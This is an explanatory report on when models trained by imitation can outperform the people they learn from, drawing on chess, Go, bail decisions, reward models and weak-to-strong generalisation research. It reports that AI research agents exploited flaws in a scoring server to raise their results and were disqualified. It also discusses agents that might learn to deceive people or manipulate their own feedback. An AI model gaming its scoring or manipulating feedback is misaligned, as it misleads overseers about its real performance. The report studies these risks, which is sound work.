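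Selection can work even at a temperature of 1. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90 per cent of legal questions and 30 per cent of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each is right 60 per cent of the time. If each writes 80 per cent of the text in their own field, a model that copies the mixture exactly will be right 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 per cent of the time. If each wrote half the text in both fields, it would be right only 60 per cent of the time. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat both by copying the mixture only if

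E[(*rₐ* − *r_b*)·(*gₐ* − *g_b*)] > 0.

Here *r* is an expert's expected reward on a question, *g* is that expert's share of the text on such questions, and E is the average over all questions. This means people must tend to write more on the questions they answer better than others do.

The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. Even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts, and its accuracy rose as they kept more closely to their own subjects. The paper presents selection as a remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, but by its description the false facts in the experiment were still random substitutions. A popular misconception would be much harder to overcome. Suppose ten of 1,000 people know a fact, and the other 990 all believe the same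 falsehood. If all ten and a fifth of the 990 write about it, the truth appears ten times and the falsehood 198 times. The truth becomes the more common answer only if about 99 per cent of those who are wrong don't write about it.

Generalisation was the hardest. The researchers asked the model questions that combined facts from two experts' subjects, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received, when one expert knew the screenwriter and another knew the award. The model had learned nearly all the single facts and had trained on 80,000 two-step questions that fell within one expert's subject. It answered 34 per cent of the new questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for guessing the most common answer of the right kind. Varying the wording of the single facts raised this to 37 per cent. When the researchers trained the model to write down the intermediate answer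 first, accuracy rose above 60 per cent, because each step then required a fact that one expert knew and the task became one of selection.

Abreu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect generalisation. Storing the 54,500 single facts and a rule for joining them takes fewer entries than memorising 80,000 two-step answers, so a learner biased towards simple solutions should find the rule. The score of 34 per cent suggests that real networks have only a weak bias of this kind.

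These experiments show that imitation can produce all three effects under the right conditions. Simulations can't establish how often real text meets those conditions, because the researchers chose how independent the experts' errors were and how often the experts wrote about what they didn't know. An expert who knows a fifth of the facts is also easier to beat than a good reference book. Abreu and colleagues call for tests in more realistic settings and say their scheme doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

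### A reward model is a model of the raters

People can't rate every answer an assistant might produce, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. People compare several answers to the same query, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model imitates the raters, since it learns which answers people choose, whether or not those answers are correct.

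In the usual formula, a reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r_A* and *r_B*, and predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r_A* − *r_B*)).

Suppose 70 per cent of raters choose the correct answer over a wrong one and the rest carelessly choose the wrong one. Training pushes the gap between the two answers' scores towards log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An assistant that always gives the higher-scoring answer will then be right every time on such questions, although a single rater is right only 70 per cent of the time. Combining many raters' choices cancels their scattered errors, just as it did with chess players' blunders.

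A preference that most raters share survives this process. Suppose raters also choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time when one is twice as long as the other. That adds log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to the longer answer's score. If every doubling adds the same amount, an answer eight times as long gains 1.22, which is more than it loses for being wrong. Flattery could raise scores in the same way if raters slightly prefer answers that praise their ideas.

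Raters might lose patience with an answer eight times as long, but if they never saw one, the reward model has to extrapolate from shorter answers and may do so badly. Such errors matter more when a system optimises hard against the reward model. Suppose one candidate answer in a hundred contains a phrase that the reward model scores far too highly. A system that generates four candidates and picks the best-scoring one will have at least one such answer to choose from about 4 per cent of the time. With 500 candidates, the figure is 99 per cent. As optimisation increases, the system therefore goes from mostly finding better answers to mostly finding answers that exploit the flaw. Reinforcement learning searches in a similar way, because it makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common over many rounds of training.

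Developers can replace human raters with language models, but the models also share preferences. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine language models mark other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, scored with a key, the Qwen model got 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A system trained on such marks could improve its score by becoming more like the judge.

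### Learning from a weaker teacher

Ratings let a system write better answers than the raters could, but only while the raters can recognise a better answer. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to know what happens when raters can't, for example because a program is too long and complicated for anyone to check. They studied an analogous case, in which a small language model stands in for the people and a large one learns from its labels.

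The experiment has three steps. The researchers train the small model, or teacher, on correct labels, and have it label new examples. They train the large model, or student, on the teacher's labels, mistakes included. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could have done. The share of the performance gap recovered is

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

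where the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered half the gap. As EleutherAI, a research group that has also studied the method, points out, a student that imitates its teacher perfectly recovers none of it.

Students usually did better than their teachers, a result that researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. The size of the gain depended heavily on the task:

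| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain training | Effect of further methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confident answers raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student were closer in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size raised it |
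| Predicting which answers ChatGPT's raters preferred | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Intermediate models did not help |

The confidence method adds a term to the training penalty that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher's labels. It relies on the student having already learned something better than those labels. Burns and colleagues' students had been trained on a vast amount of text, so the teacher's labels mostly had to indicate which task to perform. In the chess experiments, by contrast, everything the network learned about chess came from the players it copied.

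The students' earlier training also weakens the analogy with human supervision. Their training text contained plenty of human-level work, which may have made good answers unusually easy to draw out, and nobody could supply similar examples of superhuman work. Language models also learn a lot about how people behave, so a future system might imitate human mistakes more easily than these students imitated the mistakes of a small model. Burns and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

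### When the student corrects the teacher

Later theory links the student's gain to the removal of noise. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove that, on average,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + *ε*.

The misfit measures how far the student's answers are from the teacher's. The remainder *ε* is zero when the student's answers equal the average answers of all the teachers that could have produced that student. For example, the bail judges' estimates scattered around 23 per cent when the true risk was 20, and a typical judge had a squared error of 25. A student that always answers 23 has a misfit of 16 with those judges, so its squared error is 25 − 16 = 9.

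Disagreeing with the teacher therefore isn't enough to surpass it, since a student that disagreed at random would have a large misfit but also a large *ε*. A student usually has only one teacher, so it can't average over many. It has to reproduce the regular part of that teacher's answers but not the quirks.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a student model might outperform its teacher. The student may represent the task more efficiently, or its training may penalise complicated solutions or stop before it learns the teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether a student could outperform its teacher without any of these advantages, using the same kind of model and training. In its first example, the student learns from new cases labelled by the teacher, but there are too few for it to reproduce the teacher exactly.

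The gain can be large in simplified models. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study networks with a layer of random, fixed features, where a wider layer makes a stronger model. Under certain conditions, the student's error shrinks in proportion to the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth. They also find conditions under which the student improves less, or not at all. These networks are far simpler than language models, so the result doesn't predict how much any actual system would gain.

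### When the student copies the mistakes

The longer a student trains on its teacher's labels, the more of the teacher's errors it can pick up. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered a further 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak required the correct labels. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a similar pattern in a mathematical analysis of small image networks. With plenty of data, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but further training could then reduce its accuracy.

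Agreement between the two models can also show that the student has copied the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher is right on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the student gives the same answer on 80 per cent. They can both be right on at most 70 per cent, so they must both be wrong on at least 10 per cent, which is a third of the 30 per cent the teacher got wrong. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. Larger students repeated fewer of the mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them. In further experiments, students improved more when the teacher's mistakes were harder to imitate.

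Errors that follow an obvious feature are easy to imitate. For example, a teacher that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may label animals by the background. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed this case mathematically and tested the results on image collections. They compared the share of unusual examples, such as cows in deserts, in the teacher's training data with the share in the data it labels for the student. If the shares are equal, the student always beats the teacher given enough labels. If they differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student can fail to improve even with unlimited labels. Retraining the student on only the examples it was most confident about helped when the shares were far apart.

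This analysis assumes that the teacher's training labels contain only random error. The teacher makes mistakes because it has too few examples to separate the animal from the background. The reassuring result for equal shares therefore doesn't apply when the original labels are systematically biased. If people had labelled every cow in a desert as a camel, the teacher and student would both learn the wrong rule.

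A student also gains more from a teacher whose mistakes differ from its own. Goel and colleagues tested this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Their measure of similarity builds on a simpler one, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If they do so on 91 per cent, halfway between 82 and 100, their similarity on the simpler measure is 0.5. The full measure also takes account of the models' confidence and which wrong answers they give. The more similar two models were on a task, the less the student gained. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so labels from one advanced model may do less to correct another.

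### A search for better methods

A recent attempt recovered nearly the whole gap, but under conditions that human supervisors of a stronger system would not have. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to look for better training methods. The teacher and student were small Qwen models, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The Claude agents recovered 97 per cent after five more days.

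One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78 per cent, estimates when the teacher tends to be wrong, based on the teacher's confidence and whether the student's initial predictions agree with the teacher's label. It then combines both models' predictions into corrected labels, trains the student on them and repeats the process. Its estimates can be wrong when both models make the same mistake, a problem shared by estimates of doctors' error rates that rely on their pattern of agreement.

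The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit work as often as they liked to a server that scored it against those labels. The 97 per cent therefore came from a search guided by the right answers. Supervisors without those answers could still use a method found this way, but only if it also worked on tasks where nobody could score it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports mixed results on such transfer. The best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap on a mathematics task and 47 per cent on a coding task. The second-best recovered 75 per cent on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, performance improved by half a point, which could be due to chance.

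The agents also exploited flaws in the scoring, much as a system optimised against a reward model can. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, and set the student to choose it without using the teacher. On the coding task, where the model had to judge whether a program worked, an agent ran the program on some tests to get the answer. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

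### What the scores of current systems include

High scores from today's assistants don't show how far imitation alone can go, because these systems also practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known solutions and programs that must pass tests. A system that solves a problem none of the people whose text it learned from could solve may have learned how from this practice. Cunningham makes the same distinction in games, where a program that improves by playing against itself isn't imitating anyone, because it learns directly from whether it wins.

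A fairer test would score the same model before and after its practice on problems with checkable answers. Even the earlier version would not be a pure imitation model, because ordinary text contains many outcomes, such as match results, laboratory measurements and checked solutions. To isolate imitation, researchers have to control the training data, as Abreu and colleagues did with their invented world.

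## When does imitation fall short, and what does learning from outcomes add?

Imitation falls short when a model's mistake leads to a situation the training data don't cover, when experts think ahead in ways their choices don't show, and when only a few people know the right answer. Learning from outcomes can help in all three cases, but only if somebody can measure the outcomes.

### Small slips in long tasks

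A bail judge's decision doesn't affect which defendant comes next, but a driver who steers slightly too far to the left has to make the next decision from a worse position. A model trained on a careful driver's decisions has seen few examples of a car near the verge, so it is more likely to make another mistake there and drift further.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, show that the damage from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that a task has *T* steps, that a wrong step costs 1, and that the model departs from the expert with probability *ε* in the situations the expert meets. A slip at step *t* can spoil that step and all the later ones, which is *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Adding up the possible losses gives at most

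*ε*·[*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1] = *ε*·*T*(*T* + 1)/2,

which is never more than *T*²*ε*, the limit that Ross and Bagnell prove.

The table is for a model that slips once in 1,000 steps. The middle column shows the expected number of wrong steps if the model recovers at once from every slip, and the last column if it never recovers.

| Length of task | Wrong steps with instant recovery | Wrong steps with no recovery |
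|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 steps | 1 | 368 |

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If the program is wrong 1 per cent of the time when given the correct previous item, the paper's formula implies about 29 mistakes in 100 predictions when it has to use its own previous prediction instead.

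Most real tasks fall between the two columns. If an expert could take over after any mistake and lose at most *u* further steps, the model loses at most *u*·*T*·*ε* more steps than the expert, a bound that grows only in proportion to the task's length, *T*. But *ε* must then be the model's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and recordings of experts don't show how to act in those.

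Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, collects the missing examples. The model first learns from a recording of the expert performing the task. It then performs the task while the expert says what they would have done at each point. The researchers add these answers to the data, retrain the model and repeat. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, where the expert was a human, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. It makes the imitation more reliable, but the expert's answers are still the only standard, so the training can't reveal when the expert is wrong.

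This report has mostly treated bail, hiring and diagnosis as single decisions, for which *T* is 1 and errors can't compound. Chess games are longer, but weak players' records are full of blunders, so unlike a careful driver's records, they also show how people play on from bad positions.

### Thinking that leaves no trace

A chess record shows the move a player made but not the continuations the player considered and rejected. This is one likely reason the strongest Maia program plays worse than the players it copies.

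*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) puts this shortfall at hundreds of rating points. It reports the same problem in Go, where programs that imitated top experts had reached only the middle of the expert range on online servers.

The researchers gave these networks the ability to look ahead. Their search explores one line of play at a time and estimates the chance of winning at the end of it. At each point along the line, it follows the move with the highest value of

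average estimated result + *c* × *p* × √(all visits) / (visits to this move + 1).

Here *p* is the probability that the imitation network assigns to the move, and a visit is one earlier exploration of a move. The larger *c* is, the more closely the search follows human habits rather than the estimated results.

Adding a search of only 50 explorations per move made the programs better at predicting human moves. For chess players rated 1100 to 1199, accuracy rose only from 51.1 to 51.3 per cent, while for those rated 1900 to 1999 it rose from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent. For Go professionals, it rose from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. This pattern fits the idea that stronger players plan further ahead. Maia's designers had found that search made predictions worse, but they had used a standard engine's settings, which didn't keep the search as close to human play.

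Search also made the programs much stronger. At some settings they won more than 90 per cent of games against the same network without search, and still predicted human moves better than it did. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of search because both versions sampled their moves at a temperature of 1, and the plain network would have been stronger if it had always played its most probable move. Jacob and colleagues didn't test the programs against people.

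They found a similar gain in strength in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Their program chose orders to maximise

expected score − *λ* × distance from the imitation model,

where the distance measures how much the program's probabilities differ from those of the model. At *λ* = 0.1, it predicted people's orders about as well as the imitation model did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that model. At *λ* = 0.001, it predicted people less well but played better. In games among eight different programs, it averaged 32.9 per cent of the points, compared with 7.9 per cent for the imitation model.

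Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested search in games against people in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. (The lead author is not the Zhang who worked on *Transcendence*.) Their program, Allie, learned from 91 million Lichess blitz games to predict the next move, how long a person would think about it and who would win. Several versions of Allie, along with Maia, played 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. The table shows how strong each program appeared against opponents rated about 2500.

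| Program | How it chose its moves | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | Prediction of the nearest Maia network | 2138 |
| Allie | Sampling at a temperature of 1 | 2136 |
| Allie | Always the likeliest move | 2260 |
| Allie | The same amount of search for every move | 2318 |
| Allie | More search where people would think longer | 2528 |

When Allie sampled its moves, it played 364 points below its opponents. Always playing the most likely move, which works like a vote, closed about a third of that gap. Adding search and concentrating it on positions where people would stop to think closed all of it. A version that did the same amount of search on average, but didn't concentrate it on those positions, was 210 points weaker, so the choice of positions accounts for that difference. These estimates are rough because each comes from only a fraction of the games.

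The paper describes a rating of 2500 as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (*Beyond Search-Imitation*, 2026) warn against such labels because ratings from fast online games are much higher than those from tournament play. Allie matched its strongest opponents but did not surpass them.

The paper says Allie learned only from humans, but Allie was not a pure imitation model. It learned from people's moves what they tend to play, and it also learned from the results of games to estimate who will win. Its search uses that estimate to decide which of those moves leads to the best line of play.

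### When only a few people know the answer

A vote removes rare insights along with rare mistakes. Suppose 1,000 players reach the same position. Fifty find a sacrifice that wins 70 per cent of games, 600 play a natural move that wins 50 per cent, and the rest play various other moves. An imitation model that always plays the likeliest move will never play the sacrifice, and one that samples at a temperature of 1 will play it 5 per cent of the time. This may be one reason the chess program trained on players rated below 1500 failed to surpass them.

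The results of the same games would show which move is better. The sacrifice's winning rate would have a standard error of about 6.5 points and the natural move's about 2, so chance would rarely produce a gap of 20 points. But the players who found the sacrifice were probably stronger and might have won without it. A fair comparison needs players of equal strength to try both moves.

Giving the model each player's rating partly solves the problem, because the model can then predict what a strong player would do. But Allie received the players' ratings and was still much weaker than its strongest opponents when it played without search.

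A program can learn from results that a rare move is good only if it tries that move. Miłosz and colleagues took a released version of the Chessformer network, which imitates the search of the engine Leela, and trained it further by having it play against itself and rewarding it for wins. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and the share of four-move checkmates it found rose from 77 to 81 per cent. Its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. The original network had ranked the solution second in 71 per cent of the puzzles it failed, and the training mostly moved such solutions up to first. The training recovered no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 5 per cent.

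To preserve promising moves, the researchers penalised the network for abandoning any move to which the original gave a high probability. Without such a penalty, self-play settled on a single line of play. The teacher was a search program, not a group of people, but a network that has learned to reject an unusual human idea would have the same difficulty rediscovering it.

### AlphaGo with and without human games

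DeepMind's Go programs provide the best-known comparison between learning from people and learning from results. In Go, two players place stones on a board and compete for territory. The original AlphaGo started with a network trained to imitate human moves, using 30 million positions from an online server. This network predicted 57 per cent of expert moves in new positions. It then played against itself to improve, and this second stage changed the aim from predicting moves accurately to winning (Silver 2016).

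*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It began by playing random moves. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations and turned the results into probabilities for the possible moves. Its neural network then learned to reproduce those probabilities and predict who would win. As the network improved, it made the search stronger, which gave the network better moves to copy.

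AlphaGo Zero still learned by imitation, with the same −log(*p*) penalty as the networks trained on human games. But it imitated its own search, which improved as it learned, whereas the quality of play in a fixed collection of human games doesn't change.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so this score doesn't isolate the effect of human data. In separate tests, changing the network's design added more than 600 rating points, and merging two networks into one added about another 600. A player with a 200-point lead wins about 75 per cent of games.

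In a second, cleaner comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as the self-taught program's on human games. The human-trained network was stronger at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves and the results of their games, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. The human-trained network had also learned from the results of human games, so the self-taught program's advantage came from learning from its own games and search, not simply from having results.

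The table gives the ratings of the main versions, including a larger AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days.

| Program | Human games used in training? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat professionals 60–0 in 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | No | 3,055 |

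AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used much the same method but started from human games and some hand-designed features, so starting with imitation evidently didn't prevent a program from becoming far stronger than any person. The last row shows that without search, even the self-taught network was slightly weaker than the 2015 program.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to choose previously unknown variations over them. A vote among players could not have produced these variations, because no player had proposed them. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) write that the method is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That is fair for Go, where a computer can play millions of games and score each one exactly, but few other tasks allow this.

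### Starting from demonstrations and aiming past them

Researchers who want a program to outperform its demonstrators usually add something to imitation. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write that imitation generally isn't meant to improve on the expert's solutions, but they list exceptions in which the program refines what it has copied.

One addition is a reward for exploring. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, present a method called ILDE, which trains a program to maximise

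imitation reward + *λ* × surprise + novelty.

The imitation reward is high when a second network can't distinguish the program's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Surprise is high when a model of the demonstrations fails to predict what happens next, and novelty is high when the program reaches a situation unlike those it has encountered recently. The program is never given the game's score during training.

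The researchers tested ILDE on six Atari games. The demonstrations covered only a tenth of the play before the demonstrator first lost a life.

| Method | Average score relative to the demonstrator | Games in which it beat the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation reward only | 0.37 | 1 of 6 |
| Surprise and novelty only | 4.71 | 5 of 6 |
| All three (ILDE) | 5.33 | 6 of 6 |

Q*bert raises the average a lot, because ILDE scored 11.3 times as much as the demonstrator in that game. In StarGunner it scored only 1.13 times as much, and its results varied greatly between training runs. The demonstrator was a trained program, so the experiment doesn't show that ILDE can surpass skilled people.

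Most of the gain came from exploring, since the version without the imitation reward did almost as well, although it still used the demonstrations to decide what counted as surprising. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method benefits from games in which seeking novelty happens to raise the score. The improvement over other methods was smaller on simulated robot tasks, where novelty and score are less closely linked. A program that sought unfamiliar situations would be dangerous in a hospital.

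### Working out what people want

A program could try to infer the goal behind a person's decisions and pursue it more competently than the person did, instead of copying the decisions or inventing a reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call this inverse reinforcement learning and note that it can match or surpass the expert. It works only if the program can distinguish decisions that served the person's goal from mistakes.

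In a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers an easy version of inferring a person's goals from their behaviour, in which a program has unlimited computing power and a complete record of what the person would do in every possible situation. The program could then predict the person perfectly, but this would only let it reproduce their behaviour, including the mistakes. To do better, it would need a model of those mistakes to decide what to keep and what to discard, and accurate predictions can't show whether that model is right.

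For example, a judge who releases a mother with a 40 per cent risk of missing court may have underestimated the risk or put her children first. Both explanations predict her release, but a program built on the first would jail her, while one built on the second would release her.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made the problem precise in a 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of a goal, *R*, and a planner, which is the procedure that turns goals into actions. Three very different pairs can produce exactly the same behaviour:

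- a planner that always pursues its goal successfully, with the goal *R*
- a planner that always does the opposite of what its goal requires, with the goal −*R*
- a planner that ignores goals and follows a fixed list of actions, with no goal at all

More observations of behaviour can't separate these pairs, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, since Armstrong and Mindermann prove that absurd pairs like these can be about as simple as the simplest explanation available. Telling the pairs apart requires added assumptions about how people err or what they value.

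People make such assumptions all the time, for example that a chess player wants to win, or that someone who apologises regrets what they did. The impossibility result therefore means only that goals can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

Programs that infer people's goals from their choices commonly assume that people choose an option more often the more they value it. The usual formula for reward models makes the same assumption, which treats mistakes as random and serious ones as rare. This works for scattered mistakes but not for ones that most people make. If most screeners reject good applicants who have changed careers, a program would infer that rejecting them is the goal. Lowering an imitation model's sampling temperature relies on much the same assumption, since it treats uncommon choices as mistakes.

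### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue for a general move away from human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human text that can improve the best models. They add that such text can't contain discoveries nobody has made. An agent trained to reason like people of an earlier century would also inherit their mistaken physics, and only experiments could correct it.

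"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes agents that learn over long periods from the results of their actions. Their rewards would come from measurements such as a user's heart rate, exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air, rather than from a rater's opinion of an untried plan. The paper's main recent example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

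In AlphaProof's task, as in Go, a computer can check every attempt quickly and exactly. But a new drug or school curriculum may take years to test, and trying bad ones does harm. AlphaProof and AlphaGo Master also began with human examples, so they are clearer evidence for combining imitation with learning from outcomes than for abandoning human data.

Another objection is that agents trained on rewards of this kind could learn to deceive or manipulate people when doing so raised the reward, as AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in his reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Silver and Sutton suggest that users' feedback could adjust the choice of measurements and correct a badly chosen reward over time. That may work for errors that users notice, but a capable agent could also influence the feedback.

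An accurate measurement can still be too narrow. Chess puzzles have exact answers, but solving them is only part of playing well. When Miłosz and colleagues trained their chess network on puzzles alone, it improved more at solving puzzles than any other version they tested, but its playing strength fell by about 260 rating points.

### Choosing between decisions and outcomes

The choice of labels depends partly on how many outcomes are available. For the earlier defendant with a 20 per cent risk of missing court, the average of *n* judges' estimates had a mean squared error of 9 + 16/*n*. If a model instead uses the share of *n* similar released defendants who miss court as its estimate, the mean squared error is 1,600/*n*, because each outcome is only a yes or a no.

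| Number of labels | Typical error using judges' estimates | Typical error using outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.1 points | 5.7 points |
| 176 | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 1.3 points |

The judges' estimates are the better labels when there are few cases, despite their shared error, but outcomes become better as cases are added because their error keeps shrinking. If the judges' shared error were larger, outcomes would become the better labels with fewer cases.

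Selective labels can reverse the advantage of learning from outcomes. If judges release only the safer members of a group, and 15 per cent of those miss court, a model trained on their outcomes will underestimate the whole group's risk by about 5 points however many cases it has, and the judges' estimates will remain better. In New York, the data were good enough for the outcome-trained model to rank defendants better than the predicted judge did. The predicted judge achieved roughly half of the outcome-trained model's gain.

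Human decisions are also better training data when outcomes arrive too late. A screening programme that has just bought a new scanner can collect doctors' labels within weeks, but it may have to wait five years to learn which patients develop cancer, and by then the scanner may be out of date.

A badly measured outcome can be a worse training target than an expert's opinion. Arrest records, for example, reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. A model trained on people's decisions may keep some of their aims that such a measurement misses, along with their prejudices.

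When outcomes are clear, quick and plentiful, most of these reasons for relying on human decisions no longer apply. A game has a winner, a proof passes or fails a check, and a weather forecast can be compared with the next day's temperature. Human examples may still save time at the start, as they did for AlphaGo.

Many organisations have records of many human decisions but little reliable data on outcomes. A hospital with 100,000 labelled scans and 2,000 biopsies could first train a network on the doctors' labels, then correct it using half of the biopsies. The hospital could use the other half to test whether the correction had worked, at least for the kinds of patient doctors send for a biopsy.
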